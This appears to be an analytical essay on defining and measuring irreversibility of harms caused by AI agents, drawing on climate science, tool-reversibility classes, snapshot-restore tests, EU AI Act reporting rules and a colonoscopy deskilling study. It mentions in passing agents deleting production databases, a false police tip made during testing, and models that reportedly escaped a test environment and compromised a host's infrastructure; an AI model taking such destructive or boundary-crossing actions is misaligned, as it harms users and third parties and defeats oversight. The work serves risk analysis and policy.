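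If recovery means that the police know the tip is false, it took 81 days. The tip went undetected for 72 days, and the police learned it was false nine days later. The repair itself, looking up one entry and disregarding it, was probably the shortest part. Counting from the day Anthropic discovered the tip would give a recovery time of nine days, even though the false statement had been in police records since July.

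Detection time also limits what an undo function can do. Railway's 48-hour window is useless for a mistake that people find after 72 days. Under that system, recovering from a deletion takes moments if someone notices on the first day, but may take much longer or be impossible if they notice on the third. Even with an instant undo button, recovery can take longer than the damage did. If an agent deletes a file in half a second and its owner restores it two minutes later, recovery took 240 times as long as the deletion.

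The table shows the results of both tests for these cases, with k = 2. All four are irreversible under the ratio test, but only some are irreversible under the horizon test.

| Case | Disturbance time | Recovery time | Ratio test | Horizon of 1 hour | Horizon of 1 week | Horizon of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File restored by its owner | Half a second | 2 minutes | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible |
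| Course platform | Under an hour | About 24 hours | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | About 30 hours | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| False police tip | Seconds | 81 days | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible |

The false tip has the longest recovery time in the table but may have done the least harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police still called the delay unacceptable. If a detective had read the tip in July and spent weeks looking for a suspect, marking it as false in October would not have recovered the lost time.

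### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify agents' actions by what someone would need to undo a successful action, without comparing durations. Each of their "Reversibility Classes" comes with a suggested rule for when an agent should ask permission. They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

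| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
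| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a known limit | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without authorization | 115 (21.5%) |

Exact restoration has three conditions:

- Someone must have a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
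- No outsider may have seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

On the night of the deletion, a full record of the course database existed, but only AWS staff could reach it. The case therefore fails the condition about authority and seems to belong in R3. The false tip fails the condition about outsiders. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the message later, because deleting it doesn't make its readers forget it.

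This puts a tip that never reached an investigator in a higher class than the loss of a whole platform for a day. Waghmare and Sufi state that the classes don't measure severity, and that an action people can compensate for may still cause serious harm. A company that used the classes as its only safeguard would be ignoring that warning.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) has a condition similar to the one about outsiders. It calls a digital action irreversible if its legal, financial or other consequences spread through human institutions and nobody can undo them. One of its examples is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. Speed is irrelevant here too, since the consequences would be the same if the trader had taken an hour over it. But the trade is not a clear example, because a trader can often reverse a position at a price. If that price has a known limit, the trade would fit R2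 better than R4.

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (56.7%) are in R4. The ratio test would probably classify nearly all 203 as irreversible, so the classes distinguish cases that it would group together. The R4 share is biased upward because each label reflects the broadest effect a tool can have. A database tool that can erase a table gets a high class even if an agent mostly uses it to look things up.

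### How reliable the labels are

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft label for 75 tools, or 50.7%. Sufi chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six.

The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and, for 139 of the 148 tools, reviewed the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches. A second person working alone might have agreed more or less often. The sample also contained every tool in R1 and R2, the two smallest classes, where disagreement was common. If the match rate within each class held for all 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match, because labels in the large classes R0 and R4 matched much more often.

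Of the 31 tools labelled R1 (restorable), Sufi left only one in that class and moved fifteen to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. Those facts vary between companies, so they can't be settled by a label attached to a tool.

Whether reopening a closed browser tab reverses the loss of unsaved text depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved drafts into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox returned the exact text, but Safari returned an empty box. When the page saved every keystroke on the computer, all three returned the text. The browsers differed in version and setup, so the results don't show which is better at recovering text.

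### Restoring a snapshot over later work

The obvious way to undo an agent's mistake is to save a copy beforehand and restore it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files that an agent had edited and a person had then changed. They compared three methods: restoring the whole saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and merging, which removes the agent's edit and keeps everything else.

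| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovers the original | Recovers the original | Recovers the original |
| Someone edited a different paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

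Each result was the same in all four versions of the file. Restoring the whole file always returned it to its exact earlier state, but doing so destroyed a colleague's work in both cases with a later edit. The more careful methods protected that work, sometimes by leaving the problem for a person to resolve.

A database test gave the same result. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the standard undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so recovery measured only by distance from that earlier state would count as complete, even though the row was lost.

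Another failure involved Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. An agent saved a version, and a colleague saved another on top of it. The usual undo command then removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests, which used artificial files, to probe particular weaknesses. The tests show that restoring a snapshot can destroy later work, but not how often this happens in practice. People also made their changes one after another in the tests, whereas in a busy office someone might be editing a file while the restoration runs.

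Late detection makes the problem worse. Restoring a snapshot two minutes after a mistake erases at most two minutes of other people's work, but restoring one after 72 days could erase 72 days of it. People may eventually prefer to leave the mistake in place rather than lose that work. Depending on the baseline, "restored" could mean returned to the old state or to the state that would exist without the mistake.

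### Return within K steps

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions to take by trial and error, had a formal version of the horizon test before agents like Claude Code existed. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define how reversible an action is by the chance of getting back to where one started. If a program takes action a in state s, then

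φ_K(s, a) = the highest achievable probability of returning to s within K steps

"Highest achievable" means that the program afterwards follows whichever strategy gives it the best chance. A value of 1 means it can always get back in time, and 0 means it never can. In a puzzle where the player pushes boxes, a push into open space may have a value of 1, while a push into a corner has a value of 0 because the player can't pull the box out.

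K does the work of the time scale of interest. To see this, suppose that each hour a repair team has a 5% chance of restoring a lost file, whatever happened in the hours before. If one step is an hour, the probability of return within K steps is 1 − 0.95^K:

| K | Probability of return |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 40% |
| 24 hours | 71% |
| 48 hours | 91% |
| 100 hours | 99% |

The loss and the repair team are the same in every row. Someone who requires a 90% chance of return would call the loss irreversible if K is 24 hours but reversible if K is 48 hours. If K has no limit, the definition covers the categorical sense of "irreversible", in which a value of 0 means no return, however long the wait.

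The formula has no term for disturbance time. An action counts as one step whether it changes a single letter or deletes a database, so the speed problem doesn't arise. The definition also counts deliberate repair, since the program may use any available action to get back to the earlier state. And it replaces a single recovery time with a probability, which better suits a case like Grigorev's, where recovery could have taken a day or never happened.

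It has a weakness that the snapshot tests expose. The target is the original state s, so a strategy that returns to s by deleting a colleague's work counts as a full success. This is harmless in a single-player puzzle but not in an office, where an agent shares files with other people.

K also has to be converted from steps to hours to be meaningful to the people affected. An agent that acts once a second could take 86,400 steps during the day that Grigorev waited for his database. His database's deletion would therefore count as irreversible if K were 1,000 steps (about 17 minutes) but reversible if K were 100,000 steps (about 28 hours).

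## Physical and practical irreversibility

The deleted databases came back because people restored them, but both of the IPCC's definitions count only recovery through natural processes. Taken literally, that clause makes the definitions nearly useless for AI:

1. A changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes too long.
2. Software, records and institutions don't restore themselves.
3. The natural recovery time for a change to any of them is therefore infinite. Or it is undefined, because nothing in a database or a court happens independently of people.
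4. An infinite recovery time is longer than any multiple of the disturbance time or the horizon, and an undefined one can't be compared with either.

The definitions either make a misplaced file as irreversible as a lost archive or don't apply to human systems at all. They would still work for damage that AI does to nature, such as a spill from a chemical plant that an AI system controls, but most of the changes people worry about are to human systems.

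### Recovery without new effort

The second premise has exceptions, such as storage systems that keep several copies of each file and automatically replace a damaged one. These exceptions suggest reading "natural" as "without new deliberate effort", so that recovery includes whatever a system already does to keep itself going. If a storage system replaces a damaged copy overnight, the recovery time is a few hours, even though engineers had to build the mechanism. This reading doesn't change the results for the climate, because oceans and ice sheets have no engineered repair mechanisms.

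This reading is useful for measuring how long damage lasts if nobody notices it, but it covers few of the cases in the previous section. The course platform got its data back because AWS staff found a snapshot, and PocketOS did because Railway recovered it, so both losses would be irreversible if that work didn't count.

The boundary between a system's ordinary operation and a rescue is also hard to draw. AWS employs people to help customers with lost data, and their work could equally count as either. The recovery time is a day if it counts as ordinary operation and infinite if it counts as a rescue.

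### Recovery by a named actor

A more thorough repair is to replace "natural processes" with a named actor and the means available to that actor. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, take this approach to changes in societies. They define a change as irreversible for a particular party, which can be anything from one person to all of humanity, if it meets three conditions:

- The effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer.
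- The party lacks the capacities and resources to undo them, and can't acquire them.
- The change destroys something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or creates something that it has reason to consider without equivalent.

The same change can be irreversible for one party and reversible for another. A new law may be irreversible for an individual but not for the government that passed it. Pols and Romijn also discuss land in Tanzania that the government leased to foreign investors for 99 years. The leases may be reversible for the country, but they outlast the farmers who used the land.

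For AI, the condition about lifetimes is too rigid. A 20-year-old who loses access to medical records for 50 years will probably live to see them again, so the loss wouldn't count as irreversible. The condition about means is more useful, and it works without the other two. Let T₀ be the recovery time if nobody intervenes, and let T_A be the recovery time if actor A uses the means available to A. With a horizon H and a multiple k, as before, a change is irreversible for A if

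T_A > k · H

Natural recovery is the special case in which nobody acts.

| Change | T₀ (nobody intervenes) | T_A (someone intervenes) | Who intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course platform's database deleted | Infinite | About 24 hours | AWS, using a snapshot |
| PocketOS's database deleted | Infinite | About 30 hours | Railway |
| Database deleted, with no copy anywhere | Infinite | Infinite | Nobody can |
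| CO2 added to the air (5% tolerance) | Over 10,000 years | Depends on how fast people remove it | Nobody yet, on that scale |

If A can always choose to wait, T_A is never longer than T₀. Counting assisted recovery can therefore reclassify an irreversible change as reversible, but not a reversible change as irreversible. Someone could exploit this leniency by naming a powerful actor who has no intention of helping. For example, a ministry might call the loss of a town's records reversible because the state could pay to reconstruct them, although the state has set aside no money to do so. A claim of reversibility through assistance is informative only if the actor has the means to help and is willing to use them.

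### Recovery through carbon removal

Climate researchers don't always restrict themselves to natural recovery either. *Reversibility in an Earth System model in response to CO2 concentration changes* (Boucher et al., 2012) simulated CO2 rising gradually to four times its pre-industrial level and then falling at a similar rate. It also simulated falls starting from several points on the way up. Some quantities followed the CO2 almost immediately, while others lagged behind it. Most also lagged behind the average surface temperature, so the simulated world was different at the same temperature on the way down than on the way up.

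No natural process removes CO2 that quickly, so the recovery in the simulations is assisted. The paper's definition of irreversibility doesn't refer to natural processes.

Other definitions that Buhr and colleagues collected mention the means of recovery. Schwinger and colleagues (2022) call part of the Earth system reversible "through the application of CDR" (carbon dioxide removal) if, after a temporary excess of CO2, its average state falls within the normal variation of a simulation that had no excess. They stress that this doesn't mean it would recover without the removal. Yaron and colleagues (2010) define irreversible changes in soils as those that resist both natural recovery and attempts at repair.

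This research weakens the objection, because it shows that recovery time is still a useful measure when people help with recovery. But the objection still applies to the IPCC's wording, since these researchers had to use different wording.

Carbon removal also differs from restoring a backup. A backup puts the old state back directly, whereas carbon removal reduces the pressure on the climate, and the ocean, ice and forests then have to recover by themselves. A closer parallel would be switching off an AI system that has been flooding a forum with false posts, then waiting for the members to trust each other again. Kim and colleagues (2022), also in the review, point out that a system that hasn't recovered when the pressure returns to its old level may still recover if it has more time. This applies to the forum as well as the climate.

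A simulation can lower atmospheric CO2 even if no one has built the machines to remove it. At a rise of 1% a year, the concentration takes about 140 years to quadruple from 286 parts per million to 1,144. Reversing that rise over another 140 years would mean removing about 6,700 billion tonnes of CO2, leaving aside what the ocean and land absorb or release. That is about 48 billion tonnes a year, more than people now emit.

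With k = 2 and a horizon of 100 years, a change that took 140 years to recover from would count as reversible. If "available means" included machines that exist only in a model, the best-known irreversible change in climate science would no longer count as irreversible.

### Reversible in principle and in practice

Lenton, whose 2014 definition Buhr and colleagues also quote, warns that "reversibility in principle does not mean that changes will be reversible in practice." The definition covers only how the system responds once the pressure drops. Whether anyone can lower the pressure is a separate question, as with Arctic summer sea ice.

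The 2012 definition by Boucher and colleagues combines the two questions by counting a system as irreversible whether it can't recover at all or recovers far too slowly to be practical. This suits a reader who only wants to know whether to expect the old state back. Lenton's separation is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for repairs, because it distinguishes a system that can't respond from one that nobody is helping.

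Even "can't recover" has several meanings. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each sense, it identifies what the word applies to and whether the word is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement.

These fields usually treat repair differently. In Planck's sense, a process is reversible only if the surroundings can also return to their original condition. A doctor usually wants to know whether treatment can undo an injury, so a broken leg that would never heal straight by itself doesn't count as irreversible if a surgeon can set it. An investor wants to know how much it would cost to get out of a project. Similarly, a company that has lost its data wants to know whether the data can be recovered and how much that would cost.

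### Five grades of irreversibility

Several kinds of obstacle can make a change irreversible in practice, and they call for different responses. The table lists them from hardest to easiest to overcome, with invented or simplified examples.

| Restoring the baseline is... | Climate case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | A glacier melts, and the ancient air trapped in it mixes with the atmosphere | An agent overwrites the only copy of a recording |
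| Possible only with technology that nobody has yet | A species dies out, but museums keep samples of its DNA | An agent deletes the only key to a strongly encrypted archive |
| Possible at a prohibitive cost | CO2 reaches four times its pre-industrial level | An agent corrupts millions of digital records, and staff would have to retype them from paper |
| Possible, but blocked by a lack of authority or agreement | People could replant a cleared forest, but the farmers who now own the land refuse | An AI system wrongly removes families from a benefits register, and the agency refuses to reinstate them |
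| Routinely possible | A storm washes away a beach, and the town brings in new sand | An agent deletes a file, and its owner restores it from a backup |

Only the top grade is physical irreversibility. The next three are forms of practical irreversibility. By comparison, Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into Reversibility Classes, with a single class for all actions that nothing could undo.

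The top grade depends on counting an approximate return as recovery. If recovery had to include the surroundings, as Planck required, every case in the table would belong in the top grade, including the new sand on the beach. The laws of motion don't strictly forbid even the glacier's scattered air from gathering again, but no actual process would make it do so, and the record of which air came from which layer is gone.

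The case with museum samples belongs one grade lower because restoring the species may be possible one day. An animal grown from old DNA might still lack what its ancestors learned from their parents, so whether the species had returned would depend on the baseline used to judge recovery.

Authority matters most when the people who suffer from a change aren't the ones who can undo it. Pols and Romijn call a change "locally" irreversible if some group can't reverse it but humanity as a whole could. One of their examples is a law that harms a minority who can't repeal it by themselves. The families on the benefits register are in the same position. Money and technology aren't the obstacle, since an official could reinstate them in minutes. The useful remedy would be a right of appeal.

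Pols and Romijn call a change "universally" irreversible if humanity couldn't meaningfully reverse it even by working together, and they give the melting of the Greenland ice sheet as an example. Global Tipping Points describes ice sheets as "technically reversible", but adds that regrowing Greenland's ice would require temperatures below pre-industrial levels and take much longer than the present losses. Both descriptions can be true if the ice could return but no one alive today would benefit.

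The grades therefore can't replace recovery time. Planting a seedling is cheap and routine, but an old forest takes centuries to return. A full description needs both the obstacle and how long recovery would take once someone overcame it.

### Revoking a decision and reversing its effects

People can often cancel a decision to use an AI system without undoing what it has already done. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, a cost that changes over time. Reversibility, in contrast, is a property of the affected system, defined as the ability "to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system".

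Anthropic could have stopped its test at any moment, but the false tip would still have been in the police's records. Conversely, a city might sign a ten-year contract for an AI system that sets parking prices and have no affordable way out. If the system sets a wrong price, staff can correct it the same day, so the effects are easy to reverse even though the decision to use the system is not.

Verbruggen describes reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to "preclusion", with irreversibility as an absolute end. Where a change falls depends on three variables:

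- how long its effects last
- how much it costs to revoke
- how easily something else can take the place of what was lost

Recovery time directly captures only the first of these. Cost matters because a larger budget can often shorten recovery. If one person needs 20 years to retype a set of corrupted records, 20 people might need only one year.

Substitution matters because a replacement may restore a function without restoring the original. If a bank loses a payment record, the other bank's copy serves just as well, but a family that loses its only wedding photographs can't replace them with pictures of another wedding. Verbruggen allows for this by letting people give different weights to a thing's identity and its function.

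Pols and Romijn argue that definitions based only on function, including Verbruggen's, risk overlooking things that people value for their own sake. If the Eiffel Tower were destroyed, Paris could rebuild it, but some people would say the original was gone. Pols and Romijn also distinguish substitutes from compensation. Bread may compensate for the loss of a glass of water, but it isn't a substitute, because it doesn't quench thirst. By the same reasoning, a refund from the cloud provider doesn't make the loss of the photographs reversible.

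### Why the date matters

Whether a change is practically irreversible depends on what people can do, so the answer can change even if the damage doesn't. Suppose an agent deletes the only key to an encrypted archive in 2026, and someone discovers how to break the encryption in 2040. Once a new technology is involved, the recovery time has two parts:

recovery time = time until the means exist + time needed to use them

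If decrypting the archive takes another year, the recovery time is 15 years. With k = 2, the loss was reversible over a 20-year horizon but irreversible over a five-year one. Nobody could have calculated this in 2026, because nobody knew then that 14 years would pass before decryption began.

In 2026, nobody could restore the archive with the means available, and the discovery in 2040 doesn't change that. But the forecast that nobody would ever restore it turned out to be wrong. These two claims are easy to confuse. Solomon and colleagues avoided this confusion in their 2009 paper on CO2 by assuming that no technology would remove gases from the air or cool the planet. Their result remains correct under that assumption even if such technology becomes available.

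Changes can also become harder to reverse, as when Railway's 48-hour window closes. Companies shred paper originals, and the engineers who understood an old system retire. A company that waits for better recovery tools may lose the material those tools would need.

Technology that is only expected should therefore not count as available. Buhr and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate how repairable an ecosystem is to justify what they want to do or their inaction. The same temptation exists with AI, especially because AI might also help repair the damage it causes. Anyone who claims that a loss is reversible should state who could reverse it, with what means, and as of what date.

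### "Irreversible" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows what happens when a legal duty depends on this word. Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is "serious" if it causes any of four outcomes, even indirectly:

- (a) death, or serious damage to someone's health
- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" to the management or operation of critical infrastructure
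- (c) a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Only point (b) requires irreversibility. A week-long blackout that ends with the whole grid working again may be serious without meeting point (b), but it would meet point (a) if someone died as a result.

The European Commission's draft guidance on these reports lists five factors to consider in deciding whether a disruption is irreversible. Four refer to rebuilding, repairing, restoring or replacing something, and none depends on natural recovery alone, so the guidance avoids the problem with the IPCC's "natural processes" clause. The classification in the last two columns is an interpretation and is not part of the guidance.

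| Factor in the draft guidance | Concerns time? | Concerns means? |
|---|---|---|
| The disruption requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or destroys specialized equipment that isn't readily available | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Contamination of water, soil or air | No | No |
| Loss or corruption of essential records that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct | No | Yes |
| Permanent disablement of a critical site, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace | Yes, years | Yes |
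| Loss of a satellite or similar asset that gives up its orbital slot or frequency, and whose replacement typically takes years | Yes, years | Yes, probably including permission |

The factors for substations and satellites amount to a horizon test of roughly a few years. None of the five factors concerns how quickly the damage occurred, so the draft does not use the ratio test.

Contamination differs from the other factors on the list because it is a type of damage, with no condition on how long it lasts or how hard it is to clean up. A chemical that washes out of a river in a day would seem to count as much as one that stays in the soil for a century. Under the guidance, the factors are only considerations, so a regulator could still decide that the one-day spill was reversible, although nothing in the list supports that decision.

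The word "permanent" is also misleading in the factor about substations, since it applies to a site that someone can repair after several years. The Act refers to the operation of infrastructure, but several of the factors refer to physical objects. If a substation burns down and the operator reroutes power within six hours, customers have electricity again long before a new substation exists. The draft doesn't settle whether the loss of service or the damage to the equipment has to be irreversible, so the fire may or may not count as irreversible.

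### Two days to report

The company that supplies an AI system (the provider) normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Two days may be too short to find out whether recovery is possible.

Suppose an AI system corrupts a regional registry of births and deaths, and the provider learns of it on Monday. The report is due on Wednesday, but specialists need three weeks to establish whether they can read an old set of backup tapes. If they can, the disruption was reversible, and point (b) never applied.

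The European Commission says that a provider who doesn't yet know whether the disruption is irreversible should submit an initial report, which can be incomplete. In practice, during the first two days, the provider reports a serious disruption unless it can already tell that the disruption is reversible. Some reports will therefore concern damage that someone later repairs, but waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

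An initial report would be more useful if it included an estimated recovery time and what the estimate depends on, such as "three weeks if the tapes are readable, otherwise no known method". In the PocketOS case, which wasn't necessarily reportable, the data was back in about 30 hours, so the uncertainty would have ended before the deadline.

The duty may also apply less often than the wording of the Act suggests. Other EU laws already require operators of essential services to report major disruptions, whether or not they are irreversible, and usually to give a first warning within 24 hours. Where those laws apply, the draft limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. This limit covers the AI systems used in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which are the systems most likely to disrupt critical infrastructure.

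The same draft also states that an irreversible disruption reported under one of those laws should count as a serious incident under the AI Act. The two passages are compatible if an event can be a serious incident without requiring a second report, but then calling it irreversible makes little difference to the provider's reporting duty.

### Status of the guidance and the new dates

The guidance still seems to be a draft. According to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission published it on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft on a page that reflects later changes to the law.

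Those changes came in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were running late. It took effect on 27 July. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the old and new dates for the requirements on high-risk systems:

| High-risk AI systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
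| Systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure or recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed. The Commission had proposed making them depend on whether the standards were ready, but lawmakers dropped that idea, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

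Latvijas Banka gives the new dates for incident reporting too. However, the amended *Article 113* postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main requirements for them without naming Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. Article 73 may therefore have legally applied since August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that identify those systems don't apply until December 2027.

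The draft guidance doesn't cover a separate duty that applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. They consider the incident reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

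## Slow recovery, hysteresis and terminal loss, tested on human skills

A long recovery time doesn't reveal why a system has failed to return to its baseline. There are three possible reasons:

- Slow recovery: the system is on its way back and needs more time.
- Hysteresis: the system has settled into a new stable state. It stays there after the pressure returns to its old level, and only a larger push can bring it back.
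- Terminal loss: no path back exists, however long people wait or however hard they push.

Skills can show slow recovery, hysteresis and terminal loss. A translator who has relied on AI for a year may take a few months to regain their skill after they stop using it. A hospital where every doctor reads scans with AI may have nobody left to teach unaided reading, so switching off the AI wouldn't be enough to restore the skill, and the hospital would have to bring in teachers. If the last person who knew an unrecorded craft dies, others can't recover exactly what that person knew by practicing.

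Some ecologists already separate these cases. Buhr and colleagues quote a study of grassland that had turned into juniper woodland. The study distinguishes "truly irreversible" changes from "hysteretic" ones, a distinction the IPCC's definitions don't make.

### A system with two resting states

A single equation is enough to produce hysteresis. Hankel and Tziperman (2022), in *An approach for projecting the timing of abrupt winter Arctic sea ice*, use one in which a state x responds to a changing pressure P. With one of their choices of constants, it is

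dx/dt = x − x³ + P

With no pressure, the right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so x stops changing there. The states −1 and 1 are stable, because x returns to them after a small nudge. Even the slightest nudge away from 0 sends x towards −1 or 1, so 0 is unstable.

Suppose −1 is the baseline. The table follows x as someone changes the pressure and waits each time for x to settle.

| Step | Pressure | Where x settles |
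|---|---|---|
| 1. Start at the baseline | 0 | −1 |
| 2. Apply moderate pressure | 0.3 | −0.79 |
| 3. Remove it | 0 | −1 |
| 4. Apply slightly more pressure | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| 5. Remove it | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Push the other way | −0.4 | −1.16 |
| 7. Stop pushing | 0 | −1 |

The moderate pressure in step 2 does no lasting damage. But at a pressure of about 0.385, the valley that contains the baseline disappears, and x moves to the other one. Removing the pressure in step 5 brings the old valley back, but a ridge now separates x from it, and x would still be on the far side after a thousand years. To return, x needs a push of more than 0.385 in the opposite direction.

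Greenland's ice sheet would need a similar push to regrow. According to Global Tipping Points, if the Amazon rainforest turned into savannah, it would have no viable way to recover for several centuries, even if temperatures returned to today's level.

### Slow recovery can look like hysteresis

Kim and colleagues (2022) raised CO2 in a climate model from 367 to 1,468 parts per million over 140 years, then lowered it back over the next 140. They plotted temperature and rainfall in each part of the world against the CO2 concentration. The plot formed a loop where the climate at a given concentration differed between the rise and the fall. They called the loop open, and the change irreversible, if the climate had not returned to its initial state by the time CO2 did.

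By this standard, temperature changed irreversibly over 89% of the Earth's surface and rainfall over 58%. Kim and colleagues call this a "soft definition of irreversibility" because an open loop may still close later.

Most of the temperature loops would probably close. Kim and colleagues compared them with a simple model in which temperature lags behind CO2 and has no second stable state. That model accounted for 84% of the variation in the size of the temperature loops, but only 39% for rainfall. In their illustrative version, the gap that remains when CO2 returns to its old level halves about every 35 years. The 89% therefore mostly measures slow recovery. It is based on whether the climate is back to normal as soon as CO2 is, which amounts to a horizon of zero.

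Hankel and Tziperman show that slow recovery is hard to tell apart from hysteresis in a single experiment. They built three versions of a simple model of winter Arctic sea ice. In the first, the ice had two stable states over a wide range of CO2 concentrations. In the second, it had two over a narrow range, and in the third it had only one stable state at any given concentration. All three produced a loop when CO2 rose and fell. When CO2 changed quickly, the loops looked so similar that it was impossible to tell from a single run which version had produced it.

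Changing CO2 more slowly narrows the loop. If there is only one stable state, the loop eventually closes, but if there are two, it stays open. Hankel and Tziperman therefore repeated the experiment at 18 speeds and estimated the result for an infinitely slow change. Another method is to hold CO2 steady and wait. They cite a 2013 study that did this in a climate model at two concentrations where winter ice seemed to have two stable states. At each concentration, the model ended up with the same amount of ice whichever state it started from.

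The same caution applies to skills. If a doctor performs worse on the first day without AI than before ever using it, the hysteresis loop is open, but that one measurement can't show whether the doctor's performance will be back to normal in a month.

### Different causes need different remedies

Under the horizon test, a slow recovery can count as irreversible even though its recovery time is finite. Hysteresis and terminal loss also count as irreversible, because their recovery times are infinite. The test can therefore fail to distinguish the three, and so can the ratio test.

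| | Slow recovery | Hysteresis | Terminal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time once the pressure ends | Long | Infinite | Infinite |
| Recovery time with a large enough push | Long, perhaps shorter | Finite | Infinite |
| Remedy | End the pressure and wait, or speed up recovery | End the pressure and push the system past the threshold | Prevent the loss, or find a substitute afterwards |

Counting assisted recovery, as the previous section suggested, separates terminal loss from slow recovery and hysteresis, but it doesn't separate those two from each other. Two departments might each need five years to regain a skill. One would recover just by working without AI, while the other wouldn't recover until it hired teachers. A manager who knew only the five-year figure might pay for teachers the first department didn't need, or wait indefinitely for the second to recover without them.

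### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a common measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a separate trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies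 at each centre after its arrival to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

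The last row of the table is harder to explain. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same tool raised detection by about 20%, so if the doctors' skill and patients had stayed the same, they should have found adenomas in about 34% of examinations with the AI on. They found them in 25.3%, which is below the unaided rate from before the tool arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had become worse both with and without the AI, or perhaps something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

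The centres' workload rose from 795 of these colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this increase could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra examinations to Poland's suspension of its screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They also acknowledge that the largest falls, at the two centres with the highest initial rates, could partly be a return to average after an unusually good period.

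Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such tools become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without them. A lapse of attention might end within days of the tool's removal, whereas a doctor who had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need practice. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the study gives no sign of doctors missing more of the most dangerous growths, though these were rare.

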